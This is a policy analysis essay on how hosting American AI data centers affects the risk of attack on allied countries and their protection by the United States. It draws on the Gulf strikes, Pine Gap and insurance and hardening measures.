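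In July 2026, CSIS ran a simulated Taiwan crisis for members and staff of two House committees. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that the exercise tested responses to AI-backed cyberattacks on the transport networks American forces would need. CSIS's *Red Kraken* recommends that later exercises vary how much warning officials get and how much private companies cooperate. Cooperation would matter greatly at a hosted site because a foreign company controls the machines.

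None of these games was designed to test whether an American data center makes an attack on its host more or less likely. The Naval War College institute has made "Data Center Warfare" its research direction for 2027, so better evidence may come.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan is planning AI data centers much larger than its existing ones. The Strategist's *Digital dai-ichi* puts Japan's total data center capacity at 2 gigawatts in 2024 and projects 4 gigawatts by 2030. AiSeek's *NTT Plans Up to 1 Trillion Yen Osaka Hub* (2026), summarizing a Nikkei Asia report, says NTT Data is in advanced talks with Anthropic about a site of up to 500 megawatts in Osaka Prefecture, with the first part opening in 2028. According to Telecompaper's *Mubadala considers JPY 1 trillion investment in new Akita AI data centre*, an Abu Dhabi state fund may lead a second 500-megawatt project, costing up to $6.3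 billion. Together the two could equal half of Japan's 2024 capacity.

Washington would have different stakes in the two projects. The Osaka site would serve a leading American AI developer, while the Emirates could bear much of the loss from an attack on the Akita site. Noetra, a Japanese venture building AI models for robots, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The cluster would rely on American technology, but its destruction would mainly hurt Japanese companies.

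None of the three is likely to decide whether China attacks Japan. China would have strong military reasons to bomb Japanese bases if American aircraft flew from them to defend Taiwan. If China hoped to keep Japan out of the war, bombing a data center would ruin that chance for little gain.

The most plausible exception is a warning strike on a nearly empty American-owned data center to frighten Japan. This is a guess about how China might apply a general idea in the PLA studies, which cover economic targets but don't single out data centers.

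Japan could also make its commercial sites more valuable targets. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Use of Cloud Services to Manage Defense Secrets* (2026) reports that the government is considering keeping classified defense information on cloud services, which would probably mean American ones. The government plans to set standards in fiscal 2026 for where the data may be stored, who manages it and who has access. An attacker would have a military reason to hit any commercial site that held the secrets.

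Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications calls data centers some of the country's most important digital infrastructure, and the government has made them a strategic sector for investment. Official statements do not, however, include a promise to defend them militarily.

South Korea has a closer enemy in North Korea, whose artillery can already reach Seoul. In June 2025, Amazon and the Korean conglomerate SK announced a roughly 100-megawatt AI data center in the southeastern city of Ulsan. The data center can add little to an alliance that has kept American troops in the country since the Korean War. South Korea also makes much of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If computing gives Washington another reason to defend South Korea, that reason is the memory factories, because losing them would hurt American AI companies far more than losing the Ulsan site.

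### Taiwan's southern data centers

Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, suggest that new AI data centers could change how China would invade Taiwan. Most analysts expect an invasion to focus on Taipei and the major ports. But new data centers and cable connections are going up in the south, and Vogt and Kollars think seizing them intact could become a key task for Chinese forces.

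This could plausibly be one task within an invasion, but, as with the servers in Johor, it is a weak reason to invade. In 2025, the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn announced a 100-megawatt AI data center with Nvidia, to be built in stages, starting in the southern city of Kaohsiung. Kaohsiung also has Taiwan's largest port, so China would have reasons to want the city even without the data center.

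Taiwan has no defense treaty with the United States, which in theory leaves the most room for data centers to attract American protection. But its chip factories already give Washington a much larger stake in the island than data centers would, and the data centers could lose their value to foreigners before any Chinese troops land. Sandia National Laboratories' *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* (2026) considers a blockade and mass sabotage of undersea cables more likely in the near future than open war. A blockade would leave data centers competing with hospitals for scarce electricity, and severed cables would cut them off from users abroad.

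### The Nordic countries and Britain

Google is building an 840-megawatt campus near Skien in southern Norway, according to the Modern War Institute, and Sweden is getting a $10 billion data center outside Stockholm. Cheap hydropower and cold weather draw companies north, and in Finland construction has spread to Lapland. Vogt and Kollars expect Russia to threaten such sites mainly through gray-zone attacks, but say it might also attack or seize them in a larger war against NATO.

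It is hard to imagine Russia seizing a data center at Skien, which is more than 1,000 kilometers from the Russian border. Sites in Lapland are much closer, but seizing them would mean invading Finland and starting the war that NATO exists to deter. Sabotage is the greater worry, because NATO members have promised to defend each other against armed attacks and could argue for weeks about whether a transformer fire was one. A large data center gives Russia another target for sabotage but does not strengthen NATO's commitment to defend the host.

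Europe's hosts also have to consider a crisis in which the United States is busy in Asia. CSDS (2025), a security research center in Brussels, held an exercise in November 2025 that combined a crisis over Taiwan with Russian coercion in Europe. The scenario stressed Europe's limited forces, its economic exposure to China and its growing dependence on American protection. The United States would then have to divide its air defenses between two regions, and American companies own data centers in both.

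Britain has the least protection to gain from hosting AI compute, because it already has its own nuclear weapons, NATO membership and American bases. It has also made the clearest official statement on data centers, designating them critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside energy and water. The designation brings government help with cyberattacks and outages, but no air defenses. A year later, Microsoft announced a supercomputer at Loughton, near London, with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips.

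### Pine Gap, where Australians have argued this before

Pine Gap, a joint US-Australian base near Alice Springs in central Australia, controls American satellites that intercept signals, and processes what they collect. Much of what the public knows about it comes from Desmond Ball, a scholar at the Australian National University. *The “Joint Facilities” revisited* (Tanter, 2012) reviews four decades of his work.

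Ball judged each American base by its function. He rejected the naval communications station at North West Cape as incompatible with Australian sovereignty. He wanted the government to close Nurrungar, a ground station for missile-warning satellites, or strictly limit its role in nuclear war. He reluctantly accepted Pine Gap, although he thought it was a likely Soviet nuclear target.

He had two reasons. Pine Gap's satellites picked up the data that Soviet missiles transmitted during tests, which Washington needed to check that Moscow was keeping to arms control treaties. The base also could not move, because the satellites' signals covered an area about 160 kilometers wide. Soviet ships could have listened in near a small island such as Guam, as could hidden receivers in Japan or the Philippines.

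Officials privately shared Ball's view of the danger. Pearls and Irritations' *Dangerous liaisons* quotes a secret 1980 assessment that an escalating nuclear war would probably include nuclear attacks on all three bases. Former defense minister Kim Beazley later said his government had accepted the risk "for what we saw as the benefits of global stability". Paul Dibb, a former senior defense official, recalled estimates of a million immediate deaths in Sydney. Neither man warned the public in such terms while in office.

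Experts also disagreed about what an attack on Pine Gap would do to its neighbors. Ball estimated in 1983 that a one-megaton explosion above the base would cause no blast deaths in Alice Springs, whose nearest built-up area was 18 kilometers away. Doctors who reworked his analysis in 1985 expected deaths on the edge of town and at the airport. The town's population has since grown from 16,000 to more than 26,000, partly toward the base, and Tanter considers Ball's estimate out of date.

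Tanter also disputes the case for keeping Pine Gap. He notes that satellite antennas have improved and that Ball never fully explained why the base could not move. The 2010 US-Russian arms treaty relied much less on missile test data than earlier treaties did. Pine Gap's monitoring of other countries' missiles reassures only the United States, which controls the information.

In 2014, Ball said he could no longer justify the base because it had become part of a network that combined intelligence with military operations. He objected especially to its role in finding people for drone strikes. Tanter reported Ball's change of mind in The Strategist's *Reader response* (2017), a reply to John Blaxland, a colleague of Ball's at the university. Tanter accused Blaxland of leaving out Ball's reservations and exaggerating the part Soviet sympathizers played in the protests against Pine Gap.

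### Did the base bind the United States to Australia?

Ball thought Australia hosted the American bases in exchange for intelligence and advanced weapons. Kampmark's *Des Ball* quotes him on the "residual fear" behind this arrangement, that only the Americans could save such a huge country. But the two countries signed their defense treaty in 1951, about 15 years before they agreed to build Pine Gap, so the base could not have created the defense commitment.

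Hosting US forces may have helped Australia keep American protection. New Zealand also belonged to the ANZUS treaty, and after it barred nuclear-armed ships from its ports in the 1980s, the United States suspended its defense obligations to the country. Washington evidently cares whether allies host its forces, but there is no comparable case of it withdrawing protection from an ally that turned away a data center.

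Pine Gap shows how replaceability affects both danger and protection. Ball called the base's relay for missile-warning satellite data marginal and an unlikely target, because other routes could carry the data. Tanter argued in 2012 that the signals intelligence operation had no adequate substitute, which made it a lucrative target. The lack of a substitute also gave the United States its strongest reason to want the base kept safe. Most commercial data centers resemble the relay more than the intelligence operation, so they should attract less fire than Pine Gap but also less protection.

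The comparison has other limits. The American government can keep Pine Gap staffed in a crisis, while a company can leave. Destroying Pine Gap could deprive the United States of some of its surveillance in a war, but destroying rented servers would mostly disrupt business. Australian governments could also defend the risk by arguing that monitoring nuclear weapons benefits the whole world, whereas a commercial data center offers investment and a modest number of jobs.

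Australia's planned top-secret cloud resembles Pine Gap more closely because it will hold intelligence. The government will build it at undisclosed locations, but the Lowy Institute warns that secrecy is a poor substitute for resilience, since data centers need large power and water supplies that make them easy to find.

The commercial buildup is much larger. Companies announced more than $100 billion of investment in Australian data centers between 2023 and 2025, according to the Lowy Institute, and Microsoft added a A$25 billion plan in 2026. In *Microsoft's Investment Positions Australia as Regional Digital Node*, Van der Schyff and Corera (2026) see Microsoft's plan as a chance for Australia to support its neighbors' systems in a crisis. Australian law lets the government intervene in critical infrastructure as a last resort, but they say Australia still needs to decide who would tell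 a provider which work to keep running.

Distance protects Australia's data centers from most weapons. The Strategist's *Capturing the data centre gold rush is a strategic imperative for Australia* (2026) notes that Australia is out of range of Iranian drones but within range of Chinese intercontinental missiles. Using one on a commercial data center would be reckless, because nobody watching the launch could be sure the warhead was conventional. Pine Gap, a joint US-Australian intelligence base, is a more likely target. The journalist David Uren reported in 2012 that a classified defense review had expected China to try to destroy it in a war with the United States, though the defense minister's office denied this.

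### How far the Gulf is a guide

The Gulf is a poor guide to how a war with China or Russia would begin, because such a war could turn nuclear. Iran was already at war when it hit Amazon's data centers, but China would have to weigh that risk in deciding whether to attack an American ally at all. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation in US-China relations, and that even sabotage has usually happened in wartime.

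China also has more computing of its own to lose. FPRI (2025) reports that a Chinese program launched in 2024 calls for more than 300 data centers that explicitly combine commercial and defense work. Their military role could make them lawful targets, so a Chinese strike on American data centers would risk retaliation against China's own.

The same fear could make the protector hesitate. An American president might decide that a burned-out building in Osaka or Stockholm isn't worth risking nuclear war. Nuclear weapons discourage large wars but can leave room for smaller attacks, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox. Hacking, arson and cable cutting are therefore more likely than missile strikes while the great powers are at peace.

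Once the great powers are fighting, the Gulf becomes a better guide to the risk hosts face, because hitting a data center would add little to the punishment China already expected. China also has more capable missiles than Iran, and *Superintelligence Strategy* says that nothing can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles.

Like the Gulf states, allies do not control their protector's wars. When the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, experts warned that any help from Pine Gap could make Australia a target (Doherty and Jervis-Bardy, 2025, *Involvement in US strikes on Iran could make Australia a target*). Iran could not reach Australia, but in a war over Taiwan, China could reach Japan and South Korea. An American decision to launch strikes from bases there would endanger both countries far more than any data center would.

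## Hardening, dispersal and relocation, and what they do to deterrence

After the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers, the Emirates began redesigning the Gulf's largest AI project. The original plan put five gigawatts on one campus of about 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi. In September 2026, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report, based on six unnamed sources, that the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering air defenses and putting some buildings underground. The first phase, Stargate UAE, would go ahead with some changes to protect it from air attack.

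G42, which leads the project, replied that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review. Both accounts can be true, because only the first gigawatt is under construction. Reuters could not determine how close the government was to a final plan or how the changes would affect costs and timing.

### Air defense

Interceptors can shoot down drones and missiles, and jamming can block the signals that some drones use to navigate. Three of Reuters' sources said the redesign included both. Unlike thicker walls, air defenses can also protect the power lines and cooling equipment around a data center. The host government would normally pay for these defenses, but in the Emirates the government and the developer are hard to tell apart, since Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the president's brother and national security adviser.

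Interceptors are already scarce, and air defenses fail when an attacker sends more drones than the defenders have interceptors. Two people told Reuters that Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack in the war. The base's defenders may be able to protect the data center too, but if interceptors ran short they would probably put aircraft and troops first. A missile aimed at the base could also miss and hit the data center.

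### Reinforced and underground buildings

Blast-resistant concrete can limit the damage from a small warhead such as a Shahed's, and solid rock can stop much larger weapons. Emirati officials are considering putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, but the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah have mountain ranges. Data centers already operate in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers in the United States, China and Europe.

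Building a data center inside a mountain protects the servers, but the site still depends on outside power and on cooling equipment at the surface. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so a 100-megawatt underground site would have to release about 100 megawatts of heat through that equipment. The full five-gigawatt project could use as much electricity as a quarter of the Emirates' current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). An attacker could therefore shut down an underground site by hitting power stations or transformers. The chips and data would survive, but repairs could be slow, because buyers in North America now wait more than two years on average for a large transformer. Storing spare transformers may help such a site more than adding another meter of concrete.

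The developer pays for stronger buildings, and the cost is modest compared with that of the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, whose financial model for the Carnegie Endowment compares data centers in ten countries, cite research that puts computing equipment at about 80% of capital spending. At $30 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt data center costs $3 billion, including about $600 million for everything except computing equipment. If hardening raised that $600 million by half, it would add $300 million, or 10% of the total. A year of extra digging could cost more than the reinforcement itself, because in the model, opening a 100-megawatt American site a year late reduces its lifetime value by about $550 million.

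### Spreading sites across the country

Ten sites with separate power supplies are harder to shut down than one campus that depends on a single substation. But each site needs its own grid connection, backup equipment and guards, which the developer and the electricity company have to pay for. The Emirates can disperse sites more easily than most countries because officials can order state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority.

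Inference is easy to divide among sites, since each request can go to a different one. Training is harder to divide because the chips working on a model constantly exchange results, which requires very fast links between sites. Dispersal also makes air defense more expensive, because a short-range battery that covers one campus cannot cover ten scattered sites. A host may therefore have to choose between a few well-defended sites and many exposed ones.

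Spreading data centers across a small country leaves them all within range of the same drones. Amazon had spread each of its Gulf regions over three availability zones, and it still lost data.

### Why availability zones did not save the data

Availability zones protect data only if a copy exists in more than one of them. Some cloud services copy data across zones automatically, but others, such as ordinary disks attached to rented servers, keep it in one zone unless the customer copies it elsewhere. When Amazon lost the contents of one of its three Emirati zones, customers lost any data they had kept only there.

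Services that do copy data between zones failed because their designers expected a region to lose only one zone at a time, and the war damaged several. In the Emirates, Amazon was still trying in September to recover region-wide services and material in the other two zones, according to the notice StatusGator reproduces.

The underlying mistake was to treat failures as independent. Suppose each zone has a 1% chance of failing in a given year because of an accident. If accidents are independent, two zones will both fail in the same year once in 10,000 years on average (0.01 × 0.01). If there is also a 1% yearly chance of a war in which an enemy hits both, the chance of losing both in the same year is about a hundred times greater. More zones in the same country would help only if the enemy missed some of them.

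### Copies and spare capacity abroad

Moving workloads to another country worked for most of Amazon's customers. But Christian notes that customers have to arrange and pay for remote backups themselves. He expects many to pay more to avoid relying on a single region. He also suggests using two providers, such as Amazon in the Middle East and Microsoft or Google in Europe. A second American provider in the same Gulf country would add less protection, because Iran's target lists included several of Amazon's competitors.

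A developer can cheaply store copies of an AI model's weights in several countries, but a spare 100 megawatts of computing capacity to run the model would cost another $3 billion. The developer could instead try to rent capacity after an attack, but Justin Copie, who runs the technology firm Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity for inference is. The developer could therefore still have its model but be unable to find anywhere to run it.

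The law can also prevent a move. Many government agencies, banks and hospitals in the Gulf must keep their data inside the country. Christian writes that after the strikes they could not legally restore their systems abroad and had to put up with the outage. He thinks governments may have to change such rules. Just before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine amended a law that had kept government data out of public clouds.

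### Data embassies

A data embassy lets a government store data abroad without giving up legal control of it. Estonia, which fears a Russian attack, has kept backups of important state records in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement. Estonian law governs the data, and Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the server room without permission, much as with an embassy. The government that owns the data pays for the servers and has to negotiate the treaty.

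A data embassy solves the legal problem of keeping copies of data abroad and protects the records a state needs to function, such as its land and population registers. It does little to protect AI compute, because one of ordinary size could hold a country's records and perhaps its AI models, but not hundreds of megawatts of chips.

Gulf states have been more interested in hosting other countries' data. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 under which foreign customers' data in its data centers stays subject to their own countries' laws. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would allow data embassies on its soil. Legal immunity would not physically protect these embassies from a drone. Hosting them could in principle discourage an attack, because a missile would damage the property of several governments at once. But a sensible government puts only a second copy of its data in a data embassy,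 so it would lose little and have little reason to join a war.

### Separate military sites

Moving military data into a mountain would protect it and separate it from civilian work. The separation would weaken the legal case for attacking commercial data centers, but an enemy would still have its other reasons to attack them. The defense ministry would have to pay for its own servers and would lose the cheap spare capacity of a shared cloud.

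### War insurance

War insurance protects the owner's finances, but it cannot restore lost data, and the owner still has to wait for new chips and buildings. Ordinary policies often exclude war. Even with special cover, the owner and insurer may disagree about whether a state caused the damage, which makes insurance least dependable for covert sabotage. McGuireWoods' *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* advises data center companies to prepare for such disputes.

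Prices rose sharply after the war began. Hoffman (2026), in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, quotes Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon, who said that $100 million of cover against war and terrorism had gone from $250,000 a year to $5 million. The model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues assumes much lower wartime rates. For a 100-megawatt site that cost $3 billion, the yearly premiums would be:

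| Premium | Yearly rate | Cost of insuring $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Aon's price before the war | 0.25% | $7.5 million |
| Model, short war | 0.5% | $15 million |
| Model, long war | 1% | $30 million |
| Aon's price in April 2026 | 5% | $150 million |

At the April price, the $15 million assumed in the model would have bought only $300 million of cover, a tenth of the site's cost. The model is therefore realistic only if prices fall a long way or owners insure just part of their property.

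Owners may not be able to buy full cover at any price. Before the war, Peiser said, a developer could get up to $3 billion of war cover for a single property, enough to cover a 100-megawatt data center but only a tenth of Stargate UAE. Other insurance is limited too. In *Viewpoint*, S&P Global Ratings analyst Delpuech (2026) puts the insurable value of one very large campus at $20 billion to $30 billion, while insurance limits for projects such as bridges and tunnels are typically $5 billion to $10 billion. Up to half the value of such a campus may be uninsured, according to *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026).

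Governments could fill the gap in war insurance. In March 2026, the US government's development finance agency announced a $20 billion war insurance program, but Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026) explains that it covers ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz. The agency also offers separate investment insurance that can cover political violence, typically in emerging markets. Extending US cover to Gulf data centers would move part of the risk from their owners to American taxpayers.

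### Does it still pay to build in the Emirates?

Before the war, the Emirates had a lead of 3.5% over the United States in the lifetime value of a data center, mainly because it could build faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues then modeled two wars:

| | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
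| War insurance, yearly share of capital spending | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with a US site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

If an American site is worth roughly $10 billion, the Emirati one would be worth about $170 million less after a short war and $780 million less after a long one. The modelers acknowledge that these estimates are rough. The estimates include higher construction costs from shipping disruption, but not the cost of reinforced walls and air defenses or a separate allowance for higher pay. Pay could matter because workers from abroad can leave, and Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the Emirates' AI specialists were educated there.

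But a company that expects good business in the region could ignore the short-war gap because it is small. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%, so about 1% more revenue would offset the short-war gap, and a little under 5% more would offset the long-war gap.

Companies have stayed in the Gulf, at least publicly. Attendees at a forum in June were told that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the region (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). Amazon is replacing its damaged equipment. In November, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government use of AI, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

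This is better evidence that OpenAI wants Gulf customers and money than that it considers the Gulf safe for its computers. Emirati investors would probably bear much of the loss from a strike on Stargate UAE, and they may accept lower returns to further national ambitions. Gulf money is also going to safer places. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, recently increased its commitment to a data center project in Paris.

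### How protection can weaken the protector's interest

Protective measures reduce what an attacker can gain, but some also reduce what the United States would lose if it lost the host. Hardening the machines inside the host country mostly avoids this problem, while copies and spare capacity outside the country make the host easier to abandon.

| Measure | Attacker's gain from a strike | Protector's loss if the host falls |
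|---|---|---|
| Air defense | Lower | Unchanged, or higher if American soldiers operate it |
| Underground or reinforced building | Lower | Unchanged |
| More sites within the host | Lower for each strike | Unchanged |
| Spare capacity in other countries | Lower | Lower |
| Host's own records in a data embassy | Lower | Little changed |
| Military work moved out of the country | Lower | Lower |
| Private war insurance | Little changed | Lower, because insurers worldwide share the bill |
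| American government insurance | Possibly higher | Higher |

Spare capacity abroad can still benefit the host. In the invented example used earlier, hosting left the attacker with a gain of 16 against an expected loss of 14. Suppose spare capacity abroad cuts the gain to 12. If the chance of retaliation falls only from 0.4 to 0.35, the expected loss is 12.5 (2 + 0.35 × 30), which is more than the gain. If it falls to 0.3, its level without the data center, the expected loss is 11 and the attacker still comes out ahead, though by 1 instead of 2.

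The host gives up little by allowing copies abroad if its data center hardly affected the American response anyway. If hosting had raised the chance of retaliation by only 0.02, losing that effect would reduce the attacker's expected loss by 0.6. There was no visible sign of a larger effect in the Gulf war. A host that refused to allow copies abroad to keep Washington interested would accept a definite danger to its banks and hospitals for a benefit nobody has demonstrated.

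### Can a host keep both benefits?

A host could try to keep both with a site that is hard to destroy and hard to replace, such as a huge training cluster inside a mountain, but it controls only the first condition. The American company decides how much capacity to build elsewhere, and Washington has good reason to encourage it to build more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend spreading compute among allies because a network is more resilient than "any single point of failure", which is what this host would be trying to become. Lenders may push in the same direction, since Delpuech expects them to favor data centers that owners can credibly restore. Even a site that met both conditions would not stop an enemy from bombing the rest of the country.

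A more practical compromise is to copy the data abroad but keep the scarce computing capacity at home. Banks, hospitals and government offices would have copies of their records in other countries, with enough servers there to run essential services, so an attack would put less pressure on the host's population. The large AI clusters would have no full replacement elsewhere, so the United States would still lose something if they were destroyed. That American stake lasts only while chips are scarce, and the clusters would remain attractive targets for an enemy that wants to hurt American companies.

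In return for access to American chips, the Emirates also agreed to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, which Iranian drones cannot reach. The investment gives Washington a reason to stay on good terms with the Emirates without putting another target on Emirati soil. But it gives Washington little reason to fight for the Emirates, because the American data centers would keep running even if the Emirates were under attack.

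American-operated air defense best combines the two benefits: it makes a strike more likely to fail, and it puts soldiers who can fight in the attacker's way. Research on tripwires suggests that such soldiers deter more than a token presence does. But the host needs Washington's agreement to install it, and Washington might well agree just to protect the air base near Stargate UAE, even if there were no data center there.
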